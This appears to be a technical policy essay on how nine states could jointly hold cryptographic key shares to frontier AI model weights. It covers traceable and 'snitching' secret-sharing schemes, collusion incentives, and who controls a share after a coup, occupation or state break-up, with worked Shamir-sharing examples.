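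The lattice attack is far from practical. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even against the smallest versions of the standards. The group's cryptographers still expect the attack to improve soon. They recommend continuing the transition, using the highest security level available and combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. Lattices without the extra structure look stronger because Anthropic found no better attack on them.

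Feldman described such a combination in 1987. The dealer splits the secret into two random-looking parts and shares each part under a different encryption method, so an attacker has to break both. Each state then needs two private keys, and losing either one stops it from contributing. The added protection is probably worth that drawback, but the members still rely on at least one of the two methods remaining unbroken for as long as the weights need to stay secret.

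*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the US government's deadline for its own transition is now 2030 instead of 2035, and that official advice is to build systems whose cryptography is easy to replace. Replacing the cryptography protects future messages, but not shares that someone has already copied.

Nine states are few enough that their officials could meet in one room, receive their shares by hand, check them against Pedersen commitments, and sign a public statement that the shares are correct. A state that signed could not blame the dealer later, and the log would contain no encrypted shares for anyone to store. Contributions would need similar care, because an eavesdropper who recorded six of them could decrypt them years later. The states could send them by courier or over lines protected by two kinds of encryption, and the log could record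 only the machine's receipt for each valid contribution. Outsiders would then have to trust the receipts instead of checking the proofs themselves. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the key out of a public archive.

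## Detecting states that secretly pool their shares

The contribution log records only what states send to it. Under a six-of-nine threshold, any six states could exchange decryption shares privately and open their own copy of the encrypted file without leaving a trace in the log. Publicly verifiable secret sharing helps them slightly, because they can use its proofs to check one another's shares.

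Finding the shares later would not show who leaked them either. In the 3-of-5 example, states 1, 2 and 3 can work out the whole curve from their shares, and so learn state 4's share, 14. If 14 then turned up for sale, state 4 might be innocent. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) note in *Traceable Verifiable Secret Sharing and Applications* that any quorum can work out the other shares in Shamir's scheme and in the usual verifiable versions of it.

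Cryptographers have developed two kinds of deterrent. Traceable secret sharing identifies key-holders who sell their shares, and secret sharing with snitching gives colluders evidence against each other.

### Tracing a program with shares inside it

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan (2021), in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, imagined a buyer who advertises for shares of someone else's secret. Each seller first puts its share through a function that strips out anything identifying, and the buyer's program recovers the secret from the disguised shares. Their scheme may let the owner identify a seller and prove it in court, but only if the owner obtains the functions, the program and the disguised shares. Part of each share stays hidden from the dealer, so a dishonest dealer cannot frame anyone. For a 32-byte key, each state's share would be about 8 kilobytes.

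In *Traceable Secret Sharing* (2024), Boneh, Partap and Rotem cut this to 64 bytes and made tracing much more practical. They assume that a few key-holders build their shares into a program and sell it. A buyer who feeds in enough other shares gets the secret. The tracer only has to run the program, without seeing how it works.

Suppose states 2 and 5 in the 3-of-5 example sell a program containing their shares, 2 and 1. The program takes the position and value of a third share and returns the secret. The tracer feeds it made-up shares, keeping the position fixed and changing the value by one. All results are modulo 17.

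| Position tested | Output for value 0 | Output for value 1 | Change | 1 ÷ change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | 11 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 10 |

The change is the multiplier that Shamir's formula gives the third share. If the hidden positions are p and q and the tested position is x, one divided by that multiplier is

(1 − x/p)(1 − x/q)

This quadratic equals 1 when x is 0 and is zero only at the two hidden positions. It also equals 14 at position 1 and 10 at position 3, so it must be 1 + x + 12x². This is zero at 2 and 5, so the sellers hold positions 2 and 5. Identifying five sellers under a six-of-nine rule would take about ten such queries.

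In the real scheme, each state's position is a secret random number from a huge range, which is why the share doubles in size. The tracer can keep just a one-way hash of each position. It can then recognise a position that a program reveals, but it cannot make one up to frame a state.

The method works only when there are fewer sellers than the threshold, which is a serious gap for custodians. Boneh and colleagues explain that a full quorum can recover the secret and sell that instead, which perfectly hides the sellers' identities. With a six-of-nine threshold, tracing could expose up to five governments, or corrupt officials in them, that offered their shares to an outsider, but not six governments that opened the model themselves.

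Public verification also interferes with tracing, because the tracer's test shares are false and a program that checks its inputs against the dealer's published commitments would reject them. Baghery and colleagues raise this problem, and add that a program could destroy itself after one use, before the tracer had run enough tests. They instead tie each share to its holder's identity, and expect buyers to refuse shares that fail the check. A buyer who doesn't trust the seller might well insist on that check, but close allies could skip it.

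Boneh and colleagues also offer a different scheme that needs only one successful query. But *Information-Theoretic Strong Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Farràs and Guiot, 2026) proves an impossibility result for tracing when the program can remember earlier queries. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that sellers can easily build programs that escape the guarantees of all earlier schemes. It gives stronger definitions and schemes that meet them, including for unequal access structures such as bloc quotas. Custodians who want tracing should therefore start from the 2025 work, even though the 2024 version is simpler.

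### Giving colluders evidence against each other

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case where a full quorum pools its shares. In the paper's scheme, a state that takes part in an illegal reconstruction can prove to a judge that it happened, and the judge then punishes another participant.

Collusion is hard to detect because states can use secure multi-party computation to recover the secret without showing each other their shares or anything else incriminating. Dziembowski and colleagues prevent this by making recovery depend on an enormous number of hashes. One computer can calculate hashes very quickly, but several parties computing them jointly on hidden inputs are orders of magnitude slower. In practice, one colluder has to do the computation alone, which gives that colluder proof of the collusion.

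With two states, A and B, the scheme works as follows:

1. A and B each choose a long random number and keep it secret. The dealer chooses a short one.
2. The three of them jointly hash the combination of A's and B's numbers together with the dealer's number. They send the result to the judge, but nobody learns the combined number.
3. The dealer encrypts the secret using the short number and gives A and B the ciphertext.
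4. To recover the secret, A sends its number to B. B combines it with its own and tries every possible short number until the hash matches the judge's copy.

B now has a combined number and a short number that produce the published hash. B could not have these unless A had revealed its number, so the two numbers prove that A colluded. The judge can check the proof by computing a single hash. The dealer and B cannot frame an honest A, because they would have to guess A's number. The full scheme repeats these steps many times, so colluders cannot avoid the search with a lucky guess.

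For an m-of-n rule, the dealer splits the key into shares, splits each share again, and locks the pieces between pairs of states with the two-state scheme. Each state then needs pieces from at least m−1 others. The guarantee holds only if every group of states that trust each other completely has fewer than m members.

The computation is manageable for nine states. With 128 repetitions, setup takes 81 × 128 = 10,368 joint hashes. If the designers assume that colluders can compute about a trillion joint hashes, a lawful six-of-nine decryption takes about 80 trillion ordinary hashes. A machine that computes ten billion a second would finish in a little over two hours.

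But custody lasts much longer than the auctions and embargoes Dziembowski and colleagues had in mind. Colluders who could compute 100,000 joint hashes a second would reach a trillion in about four months, and could then decrypt the model without giving anyone proof of the collusion. To resist them for ten years, the scheme would need 32 times as much work per decryption, which a data centre could still do in hours.

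Colluders might also give their shares to a third party they all trust, which could do the search and delete the evidence. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) extended the scheme to cover this case and removed the need for joint hashing during setup. Their guarantee still fails if enough states trust one another.

Dziembowski and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence also proves nothing after a lawful reconstruction, because honest states then hold the same numbers. Snitching is therefore better suited to an unopened emergency reserve than to a model in regular use.

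### What betrayal would pay

Dziembowski and colleagues compare the colluders' position to a prisoner's dilemma but leave others to set the size of the rewards. Suppose states A and B have each deposited 100 units, and secret access is worth 20 to each. If one reports the other, the judge takes the reported state's deposit and pays half to the reporter. If both try to report, each has an even chance of being first. The table gives A's payoff and then B's.

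| | B stays silent | B reports |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | 20, 20 | −80, 70 |
| A reports | 70, −80 | −5, −5 on average |

A and B each gain by reporting, whatever the other does. Both can foresee this, so they do better not to collude and get zero. The judge must not pay the reporter the whole 100-unit deposit, though, because the average in the last cell would then be +20, and two states could profit by colluding and then racing to report.

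The table assumes both states have the proof. If A only sends its number and B does the search, only B can report, so A has to decide whether it trusts B.

Colluders can also punish betrayal themselves. In *Breaking Omertà* (2025), Kelkar, Ganesh and colleagues consider a side contract in which colluders make further deposits that are destroyed if anyone reports. If A and B each deposit 60 units, reporting a silent partner earns 10 instead of 70, which is less than the 20 earned by staying silent. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reporting scheme can deter colluders who can threaten each other with large enough losses. Their best design, with a deposit of D from each member, withstands side deposits of up to roughly (m−1)D from each colluder who could report, or about five times the official deposit at six-of-nine.

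A simpler approach makes no assumption about how states collude. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme that rewards the first party to prove that it knows something about the secret and fines all the others. Under a six-of-nine threshold, this works as long as no more than four states ignore the penalties. If five do, a sixth can join them, report first and collect the reward, while the three innocent states pay fines.

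The innocent states suffer because any six shares are as good as any other six, so the judge cannot tell which six colluded. Gong and colleagues avoid this with access structures in which a few reporters identify the whole group. In one example, seven parties form seven permitted groups of three, and any two parties belong to exactly one group, so if two report, the judge can identify the third. But custodians would give up a lot of availability to punish the right state, because three absences can block recovery, compared with five under an ordinary 3-of-7 rule. The deterrent also works only if none of the seven ignores the penalties.

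### Whether this would deter governments

All these schemes work only if colluders might betray each other. Six governments that had chosen one another for a secret decryption would be unusually confident of their partners, although allies sometimes break promises, even promises to fight. They would not need a side contract to hold each other to the deal, because an ally could threaten to end intelligence sharing or arms sales, which may be worth far more than any deposit. A government that reported the others would also confess to its own breach, so the treaty would have to grant it immunity.

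Officials may be more likely than governments to report the collusion. The proof in the snitching scheme is only a few dozen bytes, and anyone with access to the machine that did the search could copy it. A new government could also find and publish it to embarrass its predecessor. The colluders could reduce this risk by wiping the machine, but the others would have to trust the state that owned it to do so.

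All nine states can reach the verdict themselves, because the check is a fixed calculation on public data and gives each of them the same answer. Collecting the penalty is harder, because the deposit must be held where its owner cannot reclaim it, and the country holding the money could freeze it or be one of the colluders.

The deposits would also have to be very large. Suppose secret access is worth $5 billion to each of six colluders, and the judge pays the reporter half of what it takes from the other five. Colluding and then racing to report loses them money on average only if each deposit exceeds $12 billion, which is nearly 5% of New Zealand's annual GDP. A state that wanted the model for a war might value access at far more than $5 billion.

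A successful report reaches the judge only after at least one state can read the weights, because a colluder gets its proof by recovering the key. Tracing takes even longer, since someone must first find the program for sale. A penalty can discourage future leaks but cannot make anyone delete the model.

### How far deterrence can lower the threshold

If deterrence works, the members can accept a lower threshold and gain availability. Suppose deterrence cuts the chance that each independent state or group would join outsiders in a leak from 10% to 5%, but has no effect on allies who can leak the model by themselves. The next table compares six-of-nine without deterrence to five-of-nine with it, keeping the chance of refusal at 10%.

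| Membership | Leak, six-of-nine, no deterrence | Leak, five-of-nine, with deterrence | Block, six-of-nine | Block, five-of-nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine independent states | 0.0064% | 0.0033% | 0.83% | 0.089% |
| Four pairs of allies and one unaligned state | 0.37% | 0.12% | 5.2% | 0.86% |
| Five close allies and four independent states | 3.4% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first two groups, five-of-nine with deterrence is better on both measures. In the third, the five allies can leak the model without involving anyone who might report them, so the lower threshold nearly triples the risk of a leak without improving availability. At six-of-nine, the allies would have to recruit an outsider, so deterrence would still cut that risk from 3.4% to about 0.9%.

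The threshold should therefore be higher than the number of states in the largest group whose members would never betray each other. In Forethought's proposed membership, five founders belong to the Five Eyes, so the threshold should be at least six. Lowering the threshold also weakens the deterrent, because Kelkar and colleagues' design can withstand side deposits of about 5D at six-of-nine but only 4D at five-of-nine.

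Nobody has measured whether such penalties would halve a government's willingness to collude, or change it at all. Until someone does, the members would be safer choosing a threshold that is acceptable even if penalties deter no one, and adding deposits and rewards for reporting as extra protection.

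## Who controls a share when a government is contested

The calculations so far assume that each key share belongs to one government and that everyone knows which. After a coup or an invasion, one group may have the legal right to use the share (title) while another has the device that stores it and the staff who run it (possession). Anyone who has the key share's secret value can compute a valid decryption share, even without title.

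### Rival delegations at the United Nations

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021, but the elected government's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, still represents the country at the UN. In September 2026 the regime again called him illegitimate, according to AFP's *Myanmar regime says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision* (2026), and it wants to replace him with a former colonel. The UN's nine-member Credentials Committee, which includes the United States, China and Russia, deferred the question on 2 December, so he keeps the seat, as DVB's *Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun retains Myanmar’s seat at the United Nations* (2026) reports.

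The committee treated Afghanistan in the same way. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021 and asked for the country's seat a month later. The committee deferred that request in December 2021 and again in later years, which left the mission to diplomats of the fallen republic. Governments also disagree on whether to recognise the Taliban; Russia did so in July 2025.

Deferring the question of who represents a country works tolerably at the UN because an ambassador can speak and vote without controlling anything at home. A key-holder, however, needs the share itself to contribute to a quorum. If Myanmar's share were in a vault in its capital, the regime would hold it, but the country's UN ambassador would have the stronger legal claim to it.

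A state could prepare for a coup by dividing its share into three pieces, any two of which are enough to use the share, and keeping two of them in separate embassies. Plotters who took the capital would then have only one piece, which is useless by itself, while loyal ambassadors could still use the share together. However, two disloyal ambassadors, or a thief who broke into both embassies, could use it without the government's knowledge.

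### Gold in London and reserves at the IMF

Venezuela shows how long a dispute over title can last when a neutral party has possession. The Bank of England holds about 31 tonnes of gold for Venezuela's central bank. Since 2019 two rival boards have claimed the right to give instructions about it. President Nicolás Maduro appointed one, and the opposition leader Juan Guaidó, whom Britain recognised as interim president that February, appointed the other.

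The lower courts disagreed about what British recognition meant. The Court of Appeal thought Britain might recognise Guaidó as the rightful president (de jure) while accepting that Maduro exercised the powers of the office (de facto), which is close to the distinction between title and possession. The UK Supreme Court rejected that approach on 20 December 2021 in *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"*. It held that courts must accept the government's statement about who is head of state, and that Britain did not recognise Maduro as president for any purpose. It also held that British courts could not question Guaidó's appointments to the board, except possibly by giving effect to rulings from Venezuela's highest court that the law behind those appointments was void. The Supreme Court sent the case back for a judge to decide whether those rulings had any effect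 in England.

In July 2022 the judge refused to recognise the Venezuelan rulings, which appeared to favour Guaidó's board, but then declined to grant the declarations the board wanted and let the other side appeal, according to Fountain Court's *Permission to appeal granted and relief denied in Venezuela gold dispute* (2022). In January 2023 the opposition dissolved Guaidó's interim government and Britain withdrew its recognition. Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency* explains that Guaidó's earlier acts kept their legal status, but Britain now recognised neither Guaidó nor Maduro. In that situation, a treaty that awards a disputed share to "the recognised government" would not determine who controls it.

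American forces captured Maduro in January 2026 and Delcy Rodríguez became acting president, but the dispute over the gold continued. In September the Financial Times reported that the government and the opposition were close to a deal to move the gold, by then worth about $4 billion, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Under the deal, Rodríguez's government would gain legal control of the gold but could not sell it immediately. The Bank of England said it could not act without a further court order, according to *Venezuela seeks to transfer disputed UK gold reserves to New York*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

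In October the two camps named a joint panel of six to press their case (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Forms Gold Panel of 6 for London*, 2026). A week later Rodríguez demanded an end to "the theft of our gold" (AFP, *Venezuelan leader demands Bank of England return gold*, 2026). On 23 November, with the gold still in London, the camps announced a roadmap that includes meetings with British officials (De La Cruz, *Delegations for National Dialogue define roadmap to recover Venezuelan gold*, 2026).

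The International Monetary Fund reached a different answer about the same government. It stopped dealing with Venezuela in March 2019 because its members disagreed about who governed the country, and resumed on 16 April 2026 (IMF statement, 2026). The Fund requires members with more than half of the total voting power to recognise an administration or deal with it. Meeting this requirement restored Venezuela's access to about $4.9 billion of its own reserves (IMF FAQ, 2026). The World Bank (2026) followed the Fund's poll the same day instead of conducting its own.

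Two earthquakes on 24 June killed more than 3,800 people (Lawder (2026), in *IMF's Georgieva, Venezuelan acting president discuss use of SDRs for earthquake needs*), and by mid-July Venezuela had drawn $346 million of its IMF reserves for reconstruction (Martinez (2026), in *Venezuela Unfreezes $346M in IMF Reserves After Quakes*). In late 2026, the same government can therefore spend its reserves in Washington but not its gold in London. A custody treaty should name a single body to decide which claimant controls a share, because otherwise each claimant will cite whichever institution supports it.

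The two freezes also harmed different people than a frozen key share would. Losing access to Venezuelan gold mostly harmed Venezuelans, whereas freezing one custodian's share makes it harder for all the other members to open the model.

### Occupation, break-up and withdrawal

Legal ownership of a share is usually clearer after an occupation than after a coup, because few governments accept the occupier's claim, but the occupier may still hold the share. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void, and Kuwait's exiled government kept control of its large investments abroad. Iraqi troops took gold from Kuwait's central bank. Iraq returned the gold after losing the war, but an occupier that returned a key share could keep a copy.

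When a state breaks up, several claimants may have respectable cases. On 24 December 1991 Boris Yeltsin told the UN that Russia would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat on the Security Council. The other members of the new Commonwealth of Independent States had agreed to this three days earlier, no UN member formally objected, and Russia took the seat without a vote. Ukraine has challenged the legality of that succession since 2022, but Russia still has the seat and its veto.

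Serbia and Montenegro tried to continue Yugoslavia's UN membership the following year without the other republics' support. The General Assembly refused in September 1992, and the country joined as a new member only in November 2000. The two cases suggest that agreement among the successors matters more than any legal formula. Custodians could require a dividing state to name one successor to its share, and suspend the share until it does.

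Possession can also pass to the wrong successor. Ukraine inherited well over a thousand Soviet strategic warheads, but Moscow kept the launch codes, and the last warheads left for Russia in 1996. A treaty could similarly require each share to be stored in a device that needs an unlocking code from outside the country. That would protect the share against a hasty coup, but whoever held the codes could also stop an undisputed government from using its share.

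A state that withdraws from the agreement usually has undisputed title to its share and possession of it. The state no longer has a duty to contribute, but its share still works and it still has a copy of the encrypted weights. North Korea kept what it had learned as a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when it withdrew in 2003, and it tested a nuclear weapon three years later. A notice period of, say, 90 days would give the remaining members time to replace their shares while the departing state could still help.

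### Frozen shares and captured shares

A frozen share is one that nobody can use. Under a six-of-nine quorum, a frozen share, like a lost one, reduces the number of refusals needed to block a request from four to three. A captured share is held by someone who would join a leak, so colluders need only five more shares. The captor will presumably not help with lawful requests, so a captured share reduces availability as much as a frozen one does.

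The next table assumes that every undisputed state has the usual 10% chance of colluding and 10% chance of refusing, independently of the others.

| Disputed shares | More shares needed to leak | Refusals needed to block | Chance of a leak | Chance of a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0.0064% | 0.83% |
| One frozen | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.0023% | 3.8% |
| One captured | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 0.043% | 3.8% |
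| Two frozen | 6 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| One frozen, one captured | 5 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0.018% | 15% |
| Two captured | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0.27% | 15% |

A leak is about 42 times as likely with two captured shares as with none, but a block is still much more likely than a leak. After two disputes of any kind, any two of the other seven states can deny everyone access.

The chance of two simultaneous disputes depends heavily on how long each one lasts. Suppose each state has a 1% chance a year of falling into a dispute, which is a guess and probably too high for stable democracies. If disputes last one year, two or more of the nine states will be in dispute about 0.3% of the time. If they last seven years, as Venezuela's did at the IMF, the figure is 11%.

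Sometimes both claimants have the share, for instance because fleeing officials took a backup. Two copies of one share count only once towards the quorum of six, so a second copy does not help anyone who already has one. But colluders can now approach either claimant, which raises the chance of a leak from 0.0064% to 0.010% if the claimants decide independently.

Venezuela's joint panel suggests a better arrangement for claimants who are still talking. The members could use the "and" rule for dividing keys to split the disputed share so that both claimants must take part. If the two agreed on half of all requests, the chance of a block would be 2.2%, compared with 3.8% for a frozen share. But the claimant who holds the share would have to give up sole control, or the other members would have to make its old share useless.

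### Replacing the shares

Holders can make an old share useless by resharing. Cryptographers call resharing proactive when the holders do it on a schedule, before they know of any theft, so that a thief who steals one share a year never collects enough from the same set. Resharing can also remove a holder and admit another.

In the 3-of-5 example, the secret is 13 and the five states' shares are 11, 2, 3, 14 and 1. All arithmetic is again modulo 17. Suppose a junta has captured state 5's share, and the other four states want to replace state 5 with a new state 6.

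1. The members agree on the new list of holders and on three existing holders who will do the work, here states 1, 2 and 3.
2. Each of the three draws a random curve of degree two whose constant term is its own old share. State 1 draws 11 + x + 2x², state 2 draws 2 + 3x + x², and state 3 draws 3 + 7x + 4x².
3. Each of them privately sends every new holder one point on its curve, called a sub-share.
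4. Every new holder combines the three sub-shares with the multipliers used for recovering the key from states 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, −3 and 1. The result is its new share.
5. The new holders test their shares on a worthless file, and then everyone destroys the old shares and the sub-shares.

| New holder | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 14 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
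| State 2 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| State 3 | 15 | 3 | 9 | 11 |
| State 4 | 13 | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| State 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 16 |

State 6, for example, computes 3×4 − 3×5 + 2 = −1, which leaves remainder 16. Nobody has assembled the key, and it has not changed. States 1, 2 and 3 can check that it is unchanged by combining their new shares, because 3×4 − 3×9 + 11 = −4, which leaves remainder 13.

The new shares lie on a different curve from the old ones, 13 + x + 7x², but both curves equal the key, 13, at zero. If the junta combines state 5's old share with the new shares of states 3 and 4, it computes 10×11 − 15×10 + 6×1 = −34. The remainder is 0 instead of 13, so combining the captured share with the new ones does not recover the key.

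All the new holders must use sub-shares from the same three states, or their shares will not combine to recover the key. A contributor could also send false sub-shares, but the others can detect this by using Feldman's commitments to check that each contributor's curve starts at its old share and that every sub-share lies on the curve. The test file should come before any deletion, since a mistake discovered afterwards could make the key unrecoverable.

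Resharing does not destroy the old shares. If states 3 and 4 secretly kept theirs, they and the junta could combine 3, 14 and 1 and recover 13 as before. Under six-of-nine, a captor needs five other states that kept their old shares. The old set becomes useless once any four of the other eight have destroyed theirs, including every backup, but no state can prove it has done this. States inclined to collude are also the most likely to keep copies. If all of them did, the risk of a leak through the old set would remain 0.043%. Replacing the holder would still cut the chance of a block from 3.8% to 0.83%.

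Splitting the key between the states and approved machines reduces the danger because six old shares are not enough without a machine, and the machines could reject requests from former members. The members can also revoke a captured signing key and generate a new decryption key for future models.

Resharing also needs a quorum. The captor will not help, so under six-of-nine any three of the other eight states can stop it by refusing to supply sub-shares. If three shares are frozen, one refusal would stop it, and if four are frozen, resharing is impossible. The members should therefore replace a disputed share before a second dispute begins, even though approving a change of holder takes seven votes under the schedule suggested earlier.

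### Deciding who is entitled to the share

Any rule for settling disputes can also be used to take a share from a government whose position nobody seriously doubts. A hostile majority of five is the most useful test, because six colluding holders could already decrypt without taking another share. If each of the other four states has a 10% chance of joining them, the five have a 34% chance of getting the sixth share they need. The next table shows what happens if the five apply each rule to one of those four states.

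| Rule | What the five could do | Their chance of reaching six shares |
|---|---|---|
| Follow UN credentials | Lobby the UN to seat a friendly claimant | 34%, or 100% if they succeed |
| Simple majority of the other holders | Award the share to a friendly claimant | 100% once the claimant has a share |
| Suspend the share | Exclude an opponent | 27% |
| Pass the share to a named custodian | Replace an opponent with the custodian | 34% if the custodian is independent, 100% if it is an ally |

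Following the UN means the five custodians don't decide which government controls a share. The UN also favours the earlier government by default, which protects against coups but could leave a share with exiles long after they had lost any realistic chance of returning. UN decisions can also be political, as in 1971, when the General Assembly voted 76 to 35 to give China's seat to Beijing instead of Taipei. If the custodians were all American allies, they might not want a committee that includes China and Russia to influence who controls one of their shares.

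A vote among the holders is faster but much easier to abuse. Five hostile states could recognise a small opposition group as the government of a sixth and award it that state's share. Resharing needs six contributors, so the five could not produce the new share alone, but an honest state that felt bound by the vote might supply the missing sub-shares and in effect help them steal the model. Requiring seven of the other eight holders to agree would prevent this, but any two of them could then keep the dispute open.

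The IMF's test would be worse with very unequal votes. The Washington Examiner's *IMF resumes relations with Venezuelan authorities for first time since 2019* (2026) reports that the United States had pressed the Fund to resume dealings, but the United States has only about a sixth of the votes and needed other members to agree. It would have 52% of the votes in Forethought's proposed project, so under a rule like the IMF's it could decide alone which faction counted as the government of any of the other eight founders.

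Suspending members helps the five hostile states least. Decryption still takes six shares, so suspending an opponent only removes a state that might have joined them. They could use suspensions to keep the model locked, but five states can already do that by refusing to decrypt it. As with expulsion, this holds only if the treaty states its thresholds as fixed numbers instead of fractions of the active members.

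Suspension is only a legal status, however, and a captor can ignore it. It also weakens availability for as long as the dispute lasts, and Myanmar's has already lasted almost six years. To keep a disputed share available, custodians could name a neutral state in advance to take it over. Afghanistan's central bank reserves offer a precedent for such a transfer. After the Taliban took power, the United States froze about $7 billion of the reserves in New York, and in 2022 it moved half to a foundation in Geneva, out of the Taliban's control.

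The named state should not already be a key-holder, or it would end up with two shares. Giving it a sealed copy of a share at the start would save time later but create another place to steal the share from. Creating its share by resharing when a dispute arises would be safer, but this requires six holders who are still willing to help.

These rules work better in sequence than as alternatives. Any three holders from different blocs could suspend a share for 30 days, which is long enough to tell a failed coup from a successful one. If the dispute continued, seven holders could approve resharing to the named custodian, which would use the share only for routine requests the members had already authorised. The share would return to the country once the UN accepted a government's credentials without a challenge, or once both claimants signed a joint request. If neither happened, the custodian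 would keep the share, and the members would have to decide every few years whether to renew the arrangement or give the country's place to another state.
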